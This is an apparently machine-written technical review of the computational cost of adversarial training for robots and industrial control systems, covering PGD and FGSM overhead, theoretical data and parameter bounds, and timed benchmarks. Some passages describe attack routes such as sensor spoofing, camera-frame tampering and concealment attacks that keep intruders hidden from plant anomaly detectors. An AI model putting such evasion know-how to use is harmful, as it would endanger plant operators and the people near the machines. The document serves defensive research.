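# The computational cost and scalability of adversarial training for safety-critical robots and industrial control systems

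## Adversarial training and the machines it is meant to protect

Adversarial training hardens a neural network by searching for inputs or disturbances that make it perform badly and training it on them. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and later applied it to robots, power grids and models that monitor industrial plants for signs of attack. It takes more computation than ordinary training, and the increase depends largely on how thorough the search is and what kind of machine the network helps to run.

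The weakness that adversarial training addresses appears in a small wheeled robot described in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021). The robot follows a person, who switches it on and off with gestures, and a neural network classifies each camera image as enable, disable or idle. The researchers shifted the pixels in an image of the stop gesture by at most two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale of each colour channel, a change the human eye cannot see. The network classified the altered image as the command to start.

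### Adversarial examples and the attack budget

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong, even though the network handles the original correctly.

How a change to the input is chosen matters more than its size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this to the way small changes add up. Suppose a unit multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the sum by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so a shift of two steps can move the sum by about 393,000*m*. Random shifts of the same size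 mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, random shifts typically move the sum by about 890*m*, more than 400 times less. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way. A network can therefore cope with plenty of random noise and still fail on a chosen change too small to see.

The attack budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and it needs a unit and a measure. The most common measure for images, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value, which is two steps in the gesture case. ℓ2 measures the overall length of the change. ℓ0 counts how many values the attacker changes, which suits a plant where an intruder can set four of eighty sensors to any value. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) reports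 that people usually miss ℓ∞ changes of up to eight steps or take them for noise.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Researchers usually measure it by running an attack, because determining whether any successful attack exists is intractable for networks of ordinary size. The resulting figure is therefore optimistic, and a better attack may later lower it.

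### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average error small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[W(\theta,x,y)\big], \qquad W(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

θ stands for the network's weights. The pair (x, y) is an input and its correct answer, such as a camera image and the label "stop", and 𝔼 is the average over 𝒟, the distribution these pairs come from. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct answer. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, and S is the set of changes the budget allows, for example every δ that moves no pixel by more than ε. W is the largest loss any of those changes can cause on one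 input. Replacing W with L in the left-hand part of the formula gives standard training.

The formula contains two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem, the maximum, is an attack that keeps the network fixed and finds the worst permitted change. The outer problem is training, which adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm. If the loss is small at the true maximum, it is small for every change in S, so no attack within the budget can succeed. This guarantee does not cover changes outside S.

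Nobody can compute the exact maximum loss for a large network, so there are two ways to proceed. One is to search for a damaging change with gradients, which may miss the worst one. The other, certified training, computes an upper bound on the loss and trains on that instead. Lechner and colleagues note that the bound gives a guarantee but takes a lot of computation, can overestimate the danger, and is hard to apply to large networks.

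### One training step

A standard training step starts with a small batch of N examples. The computer runs them through the network (the forward pass), measures the loss, and works backwards through the layers to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the backward pass). That response is the gradient. The step then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

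$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_{\theta} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

where η, the learning rate, sets how far the weights move. As *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) sets out, adversarial training keeps this update and swaps each input x_i for an attacked version, x_i + δ_i. The extra work lies in finding δ_i.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, finds it in one move. The same backward pass that gives the gradient for the weights can carry on down to the input and show how the loss responds to each pixel. FGSM keeps only the sign of that response and spends the whole budget at once:

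$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

With ε = 2, a pixel at brightness 120 goes to 122 if brightening it raises the loss and to 118 if darkening it does. The ordinary weight update then runs on x'. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the attacked and clean batches equally in the loss, whereas the min-max objective uses only attacked inputs.

FGSM is exact only when the loss changes along a straight line across the whole budget. In a deep network it usually curves, so the direction that looked worst at the start may not be worst two steps away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking several smaller steps and measuring the gradient afresh at each:

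$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here t is the step number and α is the length of each step. The projection Π brings the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For an ℓ∞ budget, it does this by clipping each pixel to the allowed range. If α is 1 and our pixel has already gone from 120 to its limit of 122, a further step pushes it to 123 and the projection returns it to 122. The search often begins from a random point within the budget. After the last step, training updates the weights once, on the final image.

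The main source of the extra computation is the PGD steps, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. An engineer cannot generate the adversarial examples once and reuse them, because they are computed against the network's current weights. Each update changes those weights, so the search has to run again on the next batch.

### What an attacker can change

Learned models do three jobs in robots and industrial plants. Perception models interpret sensor data, control policies choose what the machine does next, and attack detectors raise an alarm when something looks wrong. One model can do more than one of these jobs. The gesture-controlled robot has a second network that turns laser distance readings directly into motor commands, so it handles both perception and control.

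An attacker can reach a perception model through its sensors. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat model for robots that use large language models, lists several routes: printed patches or false signs in the camera's view, fake GPS signals, phantom points in the data of a LiDAR (a laser rangefinder), and sound at the resonant frequency of a motion sensor, which makes the sensor report false rotation. Someone with physical access can also fit a device between the camera and the processor and alter the frames on the way, where software checks cannot catch it. This last attack fits the small-budget model well because it can change every pixel slightly. A patch changes a small region by a large amount, so training against two-step changes across the whole image gives no guarantee against it. The protection an operator gets from the extra computation of adversarial training depends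 on how well S matches the attacks that could really happen.

For a control policy, the loss on a single input gives way to the cost of a whole run. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; J(\pi,\delta)$$

where π is the policy, Δ the set of allowed disturbances, and J the expected cost when the policy runs under disturbance δ. The disturbance can enter at several points:

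- The attacker can falsify what the policy observes. This does harm only if it changes the policy's decision, because the machine itself is still where it was.
- The attacker can alter the action after the policy has chosen it. *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems* (2026) describes the practical version, in which an intruder injects commands between a robot's software and its motors.
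- The attacker can disturb the physical system, by pushing the robot or changing its load. The next decision then starts from a worse position, and so does every one after it.

The first two are easy to reproduce in training, since the programmer only has to alter a list of numbers passed between functions, but disturbing the physics means changing the simulator.

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) used a second learned policy, the adversary, as the inner attack. It pushes a simulated robot at chosen points, such as the feet of a walking machine, and its budget is the force it may use. The controller and adversary take turns learning, with one held fixed while the other trains. The budget is hard to set here because disturbances compound over a run. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that too strong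 an attack can make the task impossible and leave the controller nothing to learn from, while too weak an attack teaches it little.

Pinto and colleagues worried less about sabotage than about simulators getting friction and mass wrong. They treated such errors as extra forces, because unexpectedly high friction acts like a push against the direction of motion. For this reason, an engineer who expects no attack may still want adversarial training.

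Learned models in industrial plants, unlike those in robots, usually monitor or predict rather than control equipment. An industrial control system contains programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that read sensors and command pumps, valves and motors. They report to a supervisory system, known as SCADA, where operators watch the process. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in six other countries, gives examples of AI at each level of such a plant. Some controllers run small pre-trained models for load balancing or for keeping the process in a safe state. In most of the other examples, AI looks for early signs of equipment faults, forecasts maintenance or flags threats. The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the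 loop.

The attack detector is therefore a central case for adversarial training in industrial plants. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes a common design. A model learns from normal operation to reproduce the plant's sensor readings, and the detector raises an alarm when the real readings differ too much from the model's version. To avoid setting off the alarm, an intruder who is already disturbing the process alters the readings on their way to the detector until they look normal. Stuxnet, the malware that slowed nuclear centrifuges, sent false sensor readings to hide what it was doing.

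This attacker works under limits that an attacker of images does not face. He might control only the sensors attached to one compromised controller. His false readings must be consistent, because water that leaves one tank must turn up somewhere else. He must compute them between two samples, perhaps ten milliseconds apart, and he cannot test them on the live detector without risking an alarm. Erba and colleagues distinguish a white-box attacker, who knows the detector's model and thresholds, from a black-box attacker, who knows only its general type. The inner attack in FGSM or PGD training is white-box, since the defender has full access to the network. If that attack ignores the physical limits, computation goes to readings that no intruder could produce.

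### Two methods with similar names or aims

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are largely unrelated to adversarial training, despite the similar name. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces artificial data such as images, and a discriminator, which tries to tell the artificial data from real data. Each improves by competing with the other. Robot engineers use GANs to enlarge their training data, for example by turning daytime pictures into night scenes, but this process does not search for inputs on which the robot's own network fails. Training a controller against an adversary policy resembles training a GAN in that two networks learn by competing, but the adversary policy produces disturbances aimed at the controller that the engineer means to deploy.

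Domain randomisation is a closer relative, and a cheaper rival. Instead of searching for bad conditions, the engineer draws conditions at random. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector on simulated images and varied the textures, the lights, the camera's position and the clutter on the table from one image to the next. For controllers the usual candidates are friction, mass and sensor noise. In the notation of *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021), the objective is an average over the random conditions *e*, where the min-max objective has a maximum:

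$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\,o(x,e),\,y)\big]$$

with o(x, e) the observation that the simulator produces from the relevant facts x, such as the position of an object, and the conditions e. A random draw costs almost nothing, and there is no inner attack to run. The weakness is that a good average can hide rare disasters, and, as Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, point out, the result depends on the ranges that the engineer picks. The arithmetic of the camera image suggests where each method belongs. Random draws over two or three physical quantities will soon hit the bad combinations. Over 196,608 pixel values they almost never will.

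### The kinds of cost

Hardening a model can cost its owner in five ways.

- Training computation. The inner attack adds gradient calculations to every training step. The overhead factor measures this: the cost of adversarial training divided by the cost of standard training of the same model.
- Data. A classifier may need more labelled examples. A controller needs more environment steps, each of which is one exchange of observation and action with a simulator or a machine, and an adversary policy needs experience of its own to learn from. Plants have a particular difficulty here, because records of dangerous conditions are hard to come by.
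- Model size. A hardened network may need more parameters. The inner attack ends when training ends, but a larger network costs more every time it runs, and CISA warns that AI systems may fail to meet the strict timing of industrial equipment.
- Nominal performance, meaning how well the model does when nobody attacks it. For a classifier this is clean accuracy. For an attack detector it shows up as missed attacks, or as false alarms that tire operators and stop production. The owner bears this loss all the time, while the benefit comes only under attack or disturbance.
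- Testing and retraining. CISA recommends trials on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the plant. Processes change and models drift, so the agencies also advise operators to keep updating models with new data and to include adversarial inputs in their threat models. A hardened model that learns from new data has to go through the inner attack again, and someone has to check afterwards that it is still robust.

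## Theory: why robustness needs more computation, parameters and data

An engineer can calculate in advance how much computation an inner attack adds to a training step by counting passes through the network. The data and model size that robustness requires can't be counted this way. Theorems give minimums for both, but they assume a kind of data that robots and industrial plants seldom record.

### Counting passes through the network

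Each step of a K-step PGD attack takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as a standard training step. An attack followed by one weight update therefore takes as much computation as K + 1 standard steps, as *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) estimates. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) likewise counts twice as many backward passes as standard training for FGSM, three times as many for two-step PGD and four times as many for three-step PGD. *Fast is better than free* (2020) and *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) leave out the weight update and put the factor at K.

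The usual estimate is that adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes 11 times as much computation as standard training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers with such an attack and counted the arithmetic operations with software. Each of their training steps took 27 times as many operations as a forward pass. A standard training step takes about 3 times as many as a forward pass, so the ratio was about 9 rather than 11.

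A standard training step takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, while an attack step takes about as much as two. In a training step, the backward pass normally computes two gradients in each layer, and each takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass. The gradient for the layer's weights is used to update them, and the gradient for its inputs is used to continue the backward pass to the layer below. An attack changes the image but not the weights, so it can skip the weight gradients.

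In units of one forward pass, the 27 consists of:

- 20 for the ten attack steps
- 1 for a pass on the clean image, because the attack compares its output with the clean one
- 2 for passes on the clean and the attacked image, to compute the training loss
- 4 for the backward pass through both images.

Both images appear in the loss because Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the clean image. The penalty grows with the difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions. Eleven standard steps would take as much computation as 33 forward passes. Skipping the weight gradients during the attack saves 10 and TRADES adds 4, so the total is 27, or nine standard steps. One of the passes on the clean image is a repeat, and removing it would lower the factor from 9 to about 8.7.

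The same bookkeeping works for any number of attack steps. With the ordinary loss on attacked images only, the update costs 3 and the overhead factor is

$$\frac{2K+3}{3} = 1+\tfrac{2}{3}K$$

With TRADES as Bartoldson and colleagues ran it, the 3 in the numerator becomes 7.

| Attack steps (K) | Usual estimate (K + 1) | Counted, ordinary loss | Counted, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
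| 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| 40 | 41 | 27.7 | 29.0 |

These figures depend on how the engineer writes the attack. Code that computes the weight gradients at every attack step and discards them needs the full factor of K + 1. The count also applies only when every attack runs all its steps, through the whole network, separately from the weight update. Some methods relax these conditions. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) takes the image gradient and the weight gradient from a single backward pass. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) computes the attack on a thinned-out copy of a language model, which cut the arithmetic of a training step by about a fifth but reduced robustness somewhat.

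The amount of arithmetic is also only a rough guide to how many hours training takes. The K steps have to run one after another because each starts from the image the previous step produced. More processors can split up the images in a batch, but they cannot reduce the number of sequential steps.

The last assumption is that hardened and ordinary models train for the same number of steps. This was true of Lechner and colleagues' driving networks, which all trained for 900,000 steps, but not of their LiDAR networks. Those trained for 20 epochs (passes through the dataset) with standard training and 2,000 with a form of certified training, a 100-fold increase before counting any extra computation per step.

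Adversarial training multiplies training computation by a factor that does not depend on the size of the network. With a ten-step attack, the factor is the same for a small LiDAR network and for a model ten thousand times larger, so the added computation grows in proportion to the computation of ordinary training. If robustness also requires a larger network, the total rises further.

### Why the inner attack stays approximate

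Ten PGD steps may miss the worst permitted change. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, show why a cheap method that never misses it is unlikely to exist. Their results concern classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For a classifier f with weights θ, an input x and the set B of inputs within the attack budget, they compare two problems:

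$$\text{attack:}\quad \exists\, x'\in B:\; f_\theta(x')\neq f_\theta(x)$$

$$\text{robust training:}\quad \exists\,\theta\;\;\forall\, x'\in B:\; f_\theta(x')=f_\theta(x)$$

An attacker has to find one input that works. A defender has to find weights for which no such input exists.

The attack problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. No known method solves all cases of such a problem quickly. The proof relies on ReLU networks being able to compute any formula of true-or-false logic. A fast and exact attack could therefore be used to determine quickly whether some combination of true and false values makes a given formula true, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

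Robust training is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, even when the network has to be robust on only one input. This class contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could answer any NP question instantly. Complexity theorists conjecture that it is strictly harder than NP. If they are right, robust training is harder in general than attacking, which fits the record of published defences that later attacks broke.

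Both results are about the worst case. The proofs use networks that encode logic puzzles, and they do not show whether training on real data produces similar networks. An ordinary network can be made robust trivially by setting its last layer to zero, so that it gives every input the same label. The formal problem includes a rule for which weights are valid, and the hard cases are those where this rule excludes such useless solutions.

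On ordinary networks, approximate attacks can come close to finding the nearest adversarial example. Marro and Lombardi ran seven such attacks on small image classifiers and compared the best result with the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. On average, the best result overestimated that distance by between 2.04% and 4.65%. However, seven attacks together search more thoroughly than ten PGD steps inside a training loop, and the exact distance is infeasible to compute for large networks.

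The difficulty of finding the worst-case change therefore does not raise the overhead factor, since PGD takes K steps whether or not it finds that change. But the operator has no guarantee that the trained model is robust. Proving that no adversarial example exists around even one input is as hard as finding one, in the sense that a fast method for either would give a fast method for the other. Certified training avoids solving this problem exactly by accepting a looser bound.

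Marro and Lombardi also describe a defence that works during operation instead of training. It runs an attack on each incoming input to check how close the nearest adversarial example is. This reverses the asymmetry, because beating the check is harder than running it. But the machine has to run this search for every decision, and a controller with ten milliseconds to respond may not have time.

### How many samples robustness needs

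*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the number of training examples that robust and ordinary classifiers need. It uses an artificial problem simple enough to analyse fully, in which every input has d values and belongs to class +1 or −1. Each value is the sum of a signal of about 1, whose sign depends on the class, and random noise of the order of d^(1/4). When d is 10,000, the noise can be several times the signal, so the class can be identified reliably by combining all 10,000 values, even though a single value gives almost no information about it.

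One labelled example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier with an error rate of at most 1%. The classifier uses the example's values as weights, computes the weighted sum of a new input's values and takes its sign. The sum is typically about d in size.

Now suppose an attacker may shift every value by ε. As in the linear case that Goodfellow and colleagues described, the sum moves by ε times the total size of the weights. Weights copied from one example are mostly noise, about d^(1/4) each, so the attacker can move the sum by about ε·d·d^(1/4). That is more than d unless ε is tiny. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, and the classifier holds out once

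$$\varepsilon\, d\,\frac{d^{1/4}}{\sqrt{n}} \;\lesssim\; d \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \;\gtrsim\; \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the classifier's error under attack is close to the one half that guessing would give, whatever the algorithm or the size of the network. The attacker does not need to be sophisticated, because the proof uses an attack that makes the same change to every input in a class, and the attacker can choose that change without seeing the classifier.

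For a fixed ε, the number of examples thus grows with the square root of the number of input values. The square root is about 23 for a laser scan of 541 values and about 443 for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. These growth rates come from an idealised problem and leave out the constants, so a robot engineer cannot use them to calculate how much data to collect. They suggest that hardening a camera network takes more data than hardening a LiDAR network.

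The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second artificial problem, every value is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 does not, because rounding erases any small change. Schmidt and colleagues saw the same contrast in real images. On MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, adversarial training reached about 90% robust accuracy, with only a small gap between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues later reached 74% using hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Readings such as "valve open" resemble the black-and-white case, although rounding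 does not stop an intruder who can set the reading to any value.

Some of the extra data can be unlabeled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into the ordinary classification error, which needs labels to measure, and how often the output changes when the input is perturbed, which can be measured without them. This is useful for robots and industrial plants because their sensors record continuously, and labeling the recordings is the expensive part.

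Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, on similar artificial problems, more training data can make an adversarially trained model fall further behind a standard one on clean inputs. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy can rise, fall, or fall and then recover as the training set grows. Neither result contradicts Schmidt and colleagues, whose theorem concerns accuracy under attack.

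### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network with about as many parameters as training samples can usually fit all of them. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes far more. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in the input. A small constant limits what any attacker can achieve within a given budget. For n samples with d values each and a model with p parameters, their law is

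$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. With p = n, the constant is at least of order √d. To bring it down to order 1, the model needs about nd parameters.

The law applies to models that fit the data below the noise level. Labels are partly random, for example because two people would label the same gesture differently, and a model that fits more closely than this randomness allows has memorised some of it. The proof estimates how hard it is for a smooth function to memorise. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function takes almost the same value nearly everywhere, a property called isoperimetry. If L is the function's Lipschitz constant, the chance that it separates one randomly labelled point from another is about e^(−d/L²), and the chance that it matches n random labels is about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly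 e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to match the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

Bubeck and Sellke also showed that the bound is close to the best possible. A function that stores all n samples, with a smooth bump around each, needs n(d + 1) parameters and has a small Lipschitz constant.

Engineers can distil a large robust network for a robot with a small onboard computer, meaning they train a small network to copy the large one's outputs. The law still applies to the small network, and distillation can loosen the bound only by a logarithmic factor in the size of the large one.

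### The rule applied to two robot datasets

The person-following robot that Lechner and colleagues built has a laser network that outputs one of seven possible movements. Its gesture network is a standard image model called ResNet50, trained on 90% of a set of 2,029 images.

| | Laser scans | Gesture images |
|---|---|---|
| Values per input (d) | 541 | 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 |
| Training samples (n) | 2,705 | about 1,826 |
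| nd | 1.46 million | 359 million |
| Parameters in the network | 360,000 | 24 million |
| Shortfall | 4 times | 15 times |
| Dimension at which the network would be large enough | 133 | about 13,000 |

Taken at face value, the law implies that both networks are too small to fit their data smoothly. Lechner and colleagues cite it as a reason to try larger networks, but widening the laser network to as many as 5.7 million parameters, well past nd, improved accuracy by only a few points.

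Taken at face value, the rule may overstate the parameters needed, because d counts every number in an input file, and many of those numbers are related. Neighbouring laser beams usually hit the same wall or leg, and neighbouring pixels mostly share a colour. The rule should instead use the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which real inputs vary. Bubeck and Sellke quote estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and about 40 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with around 200,000 values each. If gesture images had an effective dimension of 40, the network would need about 73,000 parameters, and ResNet50 would be more than 300 times larger than the rule requires. The laser network is large enough if scans vary in fewer than 133 independent ways, which seems likely for a robot following one person around a building.

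Effective dimension also makes the law fit the one experiment that Bubeck and Sellke examined in detail. Mądry and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on MNIST, and robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, then rose gradually to about 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that robustness needs 1 to 10 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative.

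A low effective dimension means that the theorem does not rule out a small robust network. Such a network may still be impossible, because the law gives only a minimum size and some kinds of model stay fragile at any size. Data packed into a small region also behave as if they had more dimensions than they do. Finally, the variation among real images gives little information about the images an attacker makes by altering pixels, which no camera would record.

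The formal version of Bubeck and Sellke's law applies only to datasets of more than 20,000 samples. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with smaller constants, but it still requires more than 11,000 samples, and its bound on the Lipschitz constant includes a factor of 1/512. So neither theorem covers datasets of 2,705 scans or 1,826 images. The product nd is useful for seeing how the need for parameters grows with a sharper camera or a larger training set, but it is a poor guide to the total number a robot's model needs.

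### Data recorded in sequence

Robots and industrial plants record data in sequence, so each reading resembles the one before. Marro and Lombardi's results still hold for such data because they require no assumptions about how the data are generated.

Schmidt and colleagues assume that every example is drawn independently, which consecutive video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, 1,826 consecutive images would cover about a minute of film, in which one person in one room makes a handful of gestures. Doubling the frame rate would double the number of images but add almost nothing to what the network can learn. The theory therefore requires data from separate situations, which take longer to collect than frames. Lechner and colleagues faced a related problem in testing, so they collected 459 new gesture images to avoid testing on the same moments and places as in the training set.

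The law of robustness originally assumed independent samples too, but correlation between inputs is less damaging there. Peter describes a companion paper that proves the same threshold when each input depends on the one before, provided that the inputs' statistics stay constant over time and that label errors are independent from one moment to the next. The second condition is doubtful when the labels come from a person steering, because someone who turns a little late does so for many frames in a row. This leaves the network fewer separate errors to memorise, so the real threshold is probably lower than nd.

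The statistics of the input data also rarely stay constant. In a plant, they shift when the plant changes products or its pumps wear. A robot's decisions affect what its sensors record next, so a network trained on human driving receives different inputs once it drives by itself.

The factor d in the law depends on isoperimetry, a property nobody has established for sensor data. The law allows mixtures, such as a plant with several operating modes, if there are enough samples for each. According to *The Price of Robustness* (2026), isoperimetry improves on general-purpose bounds only for functions whose Lipschitz constant is below about √d. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption. In Peter's account, the bound then shrinks to √(n/p), which a network with a few thousand parameters would satisfy on either robot dataset.

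Peter's own theorem allows data with more frequent extreme values and keeps the factor d, but only if the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic term, is at most 61 times the number of samples. The laser network doesn't meet this condition, because the product is at least 1.4 million and the limit is 165,000. If laser scans have such extremes, the theorem therefore gives only a weaker bound for this network.

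Bubeck and Sellke measure changes by their overall (ℓ2) length, whereas most image attacks limit the change to each pixel separately. They expect a similar law to hold for such attacks but do not prove it. They also use squared error, while both robot networks choose between categories. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists later work that extends the law to common classification losses. Their theorem also assumes that the weights are not extremely large. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes this condition for two-layer networks, but it is necessary for deeper ones.

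The law does not apply if an engineer stops training when the network's error reaches the noise level, before the network starts to memorise. Bubeck and Sellke point this out and note that experiments have confirmed that early stopping helps. Early stopping needs no extra computation, so it is worth trying before a larger network, which the robot would have to run at every decision.

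## Timed experiments: what cheaper training methods save and lose

Adversarial training often takes fewer hours than a count of passes through the network suggests. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) timed the training of ResNet-50, the type of image model that Lechner and colleagues used for gestures, on a single graphics processor (GPU). One epoch took 19.25 seconds with standard training and 123.85 seconds with a 20-step PGD attack, or 6.4 times as long. The usual estimate of K + 1 puts this ratio at 21, and the count that leaves out unneeded weight gradients puts it at 14.3.

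### Measured time and counted passes

Wang and colleagues do not explain the gap, but their two timings suggest a cause. The attack adds 104.6 seconds to an epoch, or 5.2 seconds for each of its 20 steps. An attack step needs about two thirds of the arithmetic of a training step, so the network's computation should take about 7.8 seconds of a standard epoch. That leaves 11.4 seconds for work that the attack does not repeat, such as loading and cropping images and updating the weights. Speeding up this other work would shorten both kinds of training but raise the overhead factor towards 14. A low factor can therefore result from slow standard training rather than a fast attack.

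In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) timed complete training runs of ResNet-18, a smaller network, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The attack budget was eight brightness steps per pixel for every method except randomised smoothing. The fourth column shows each time divided by the number of epochs.

| Method | Epochs | Training time | Seconds per epoch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
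|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | 150 | 1 h 22 min | 33 | 84.2% | 49.4% |
| MART | 120 | 1 h 28 min | 44 | 81.9% | 53.0% |
| TRADES | 200 | 3 h 47 min | 68 | 82.3% | 50.8% |
| Randomised smoothing | 90 | 8 min | 5 | 74.4% | 66.1% (smaller budget) |
| CROWN-IBP (certified training) | 200 | 3 h 21 min | 60 | 35.9% | 25.8% |

Jung and Szyller decline to compare the methods by time because they used more than one type of GPU. However, only CROWN-IBP ran on a different type, so the other methods can be roughly compared. Randomised smoothing trains on noisy images without any attack, so its epoch time is a fair substitute for that of standard training. On that basis, ten-step PGD has an overhead factor of about 6, compared with 7.7 from the count.

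TRADES took almost three times as long as PGD, partly because it ran for more epochs. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where D measures how far the network's class probabilities on the attacked image differ from those on the clean one. The weight β, which Jung and Szyller set to 6, controls how much clean accuracy the engineer will give up for stable outputs.

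By the count, a TRADES epoch should take 17% longer than a PGD epoch. Here it took twice as long, and the total time varied by 49 minutes between runs, so something other than the method was probably slowing it down. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found TRADES slightly faster than MART, a variant that gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong. Their TRADES epochs took 86 seconds on ResNet-18 and 580 seconds on the much larger WideResNet-28-10, or 2.4 and 16.1 GPU hours over 100 epochs.

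### Reusing gradients

*Adversarial Training for Free!* cut the cost by using every backward pass twice. The method keeps a change δ to the images and repeats four steps:

1. Add δ to a batch and run one forward and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for the weights and for the images together.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Move δ in the direction given by the sign of the image gradient, and clip it to the attack budget.
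4. Replay the same batch several times, then carry δ over to the next batch.

Every pass used for the attack also trains the network. If the computer replays each batch eight times but goes through the dataset one eighth as many times, the total number of passes is the same as in standard training. However, the attack is weaker because each perturbation δ comes from a gradient computed before the latest weight update. The network also sees the same few images many times in a row.

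*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared 21 methods, including free training, using the same network and training settings on each dataset. It measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that often finds failures PGD misses. On CIFAR-10, free training took 33 minutes and reached 44.3% robust accuracy, using a running average of the weights from training as the final network. PGD training took just under two hours and reached 50.5% with the same averaging, about six points higher than free training, and 44.3% without it.

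### One-step attacks with a random start

*Fast is better than free* returned to the single step of FGSM but started it from a random change to each image, drawn within the budget, and then clipped the result. By the count, the overhead factor is 1.7.

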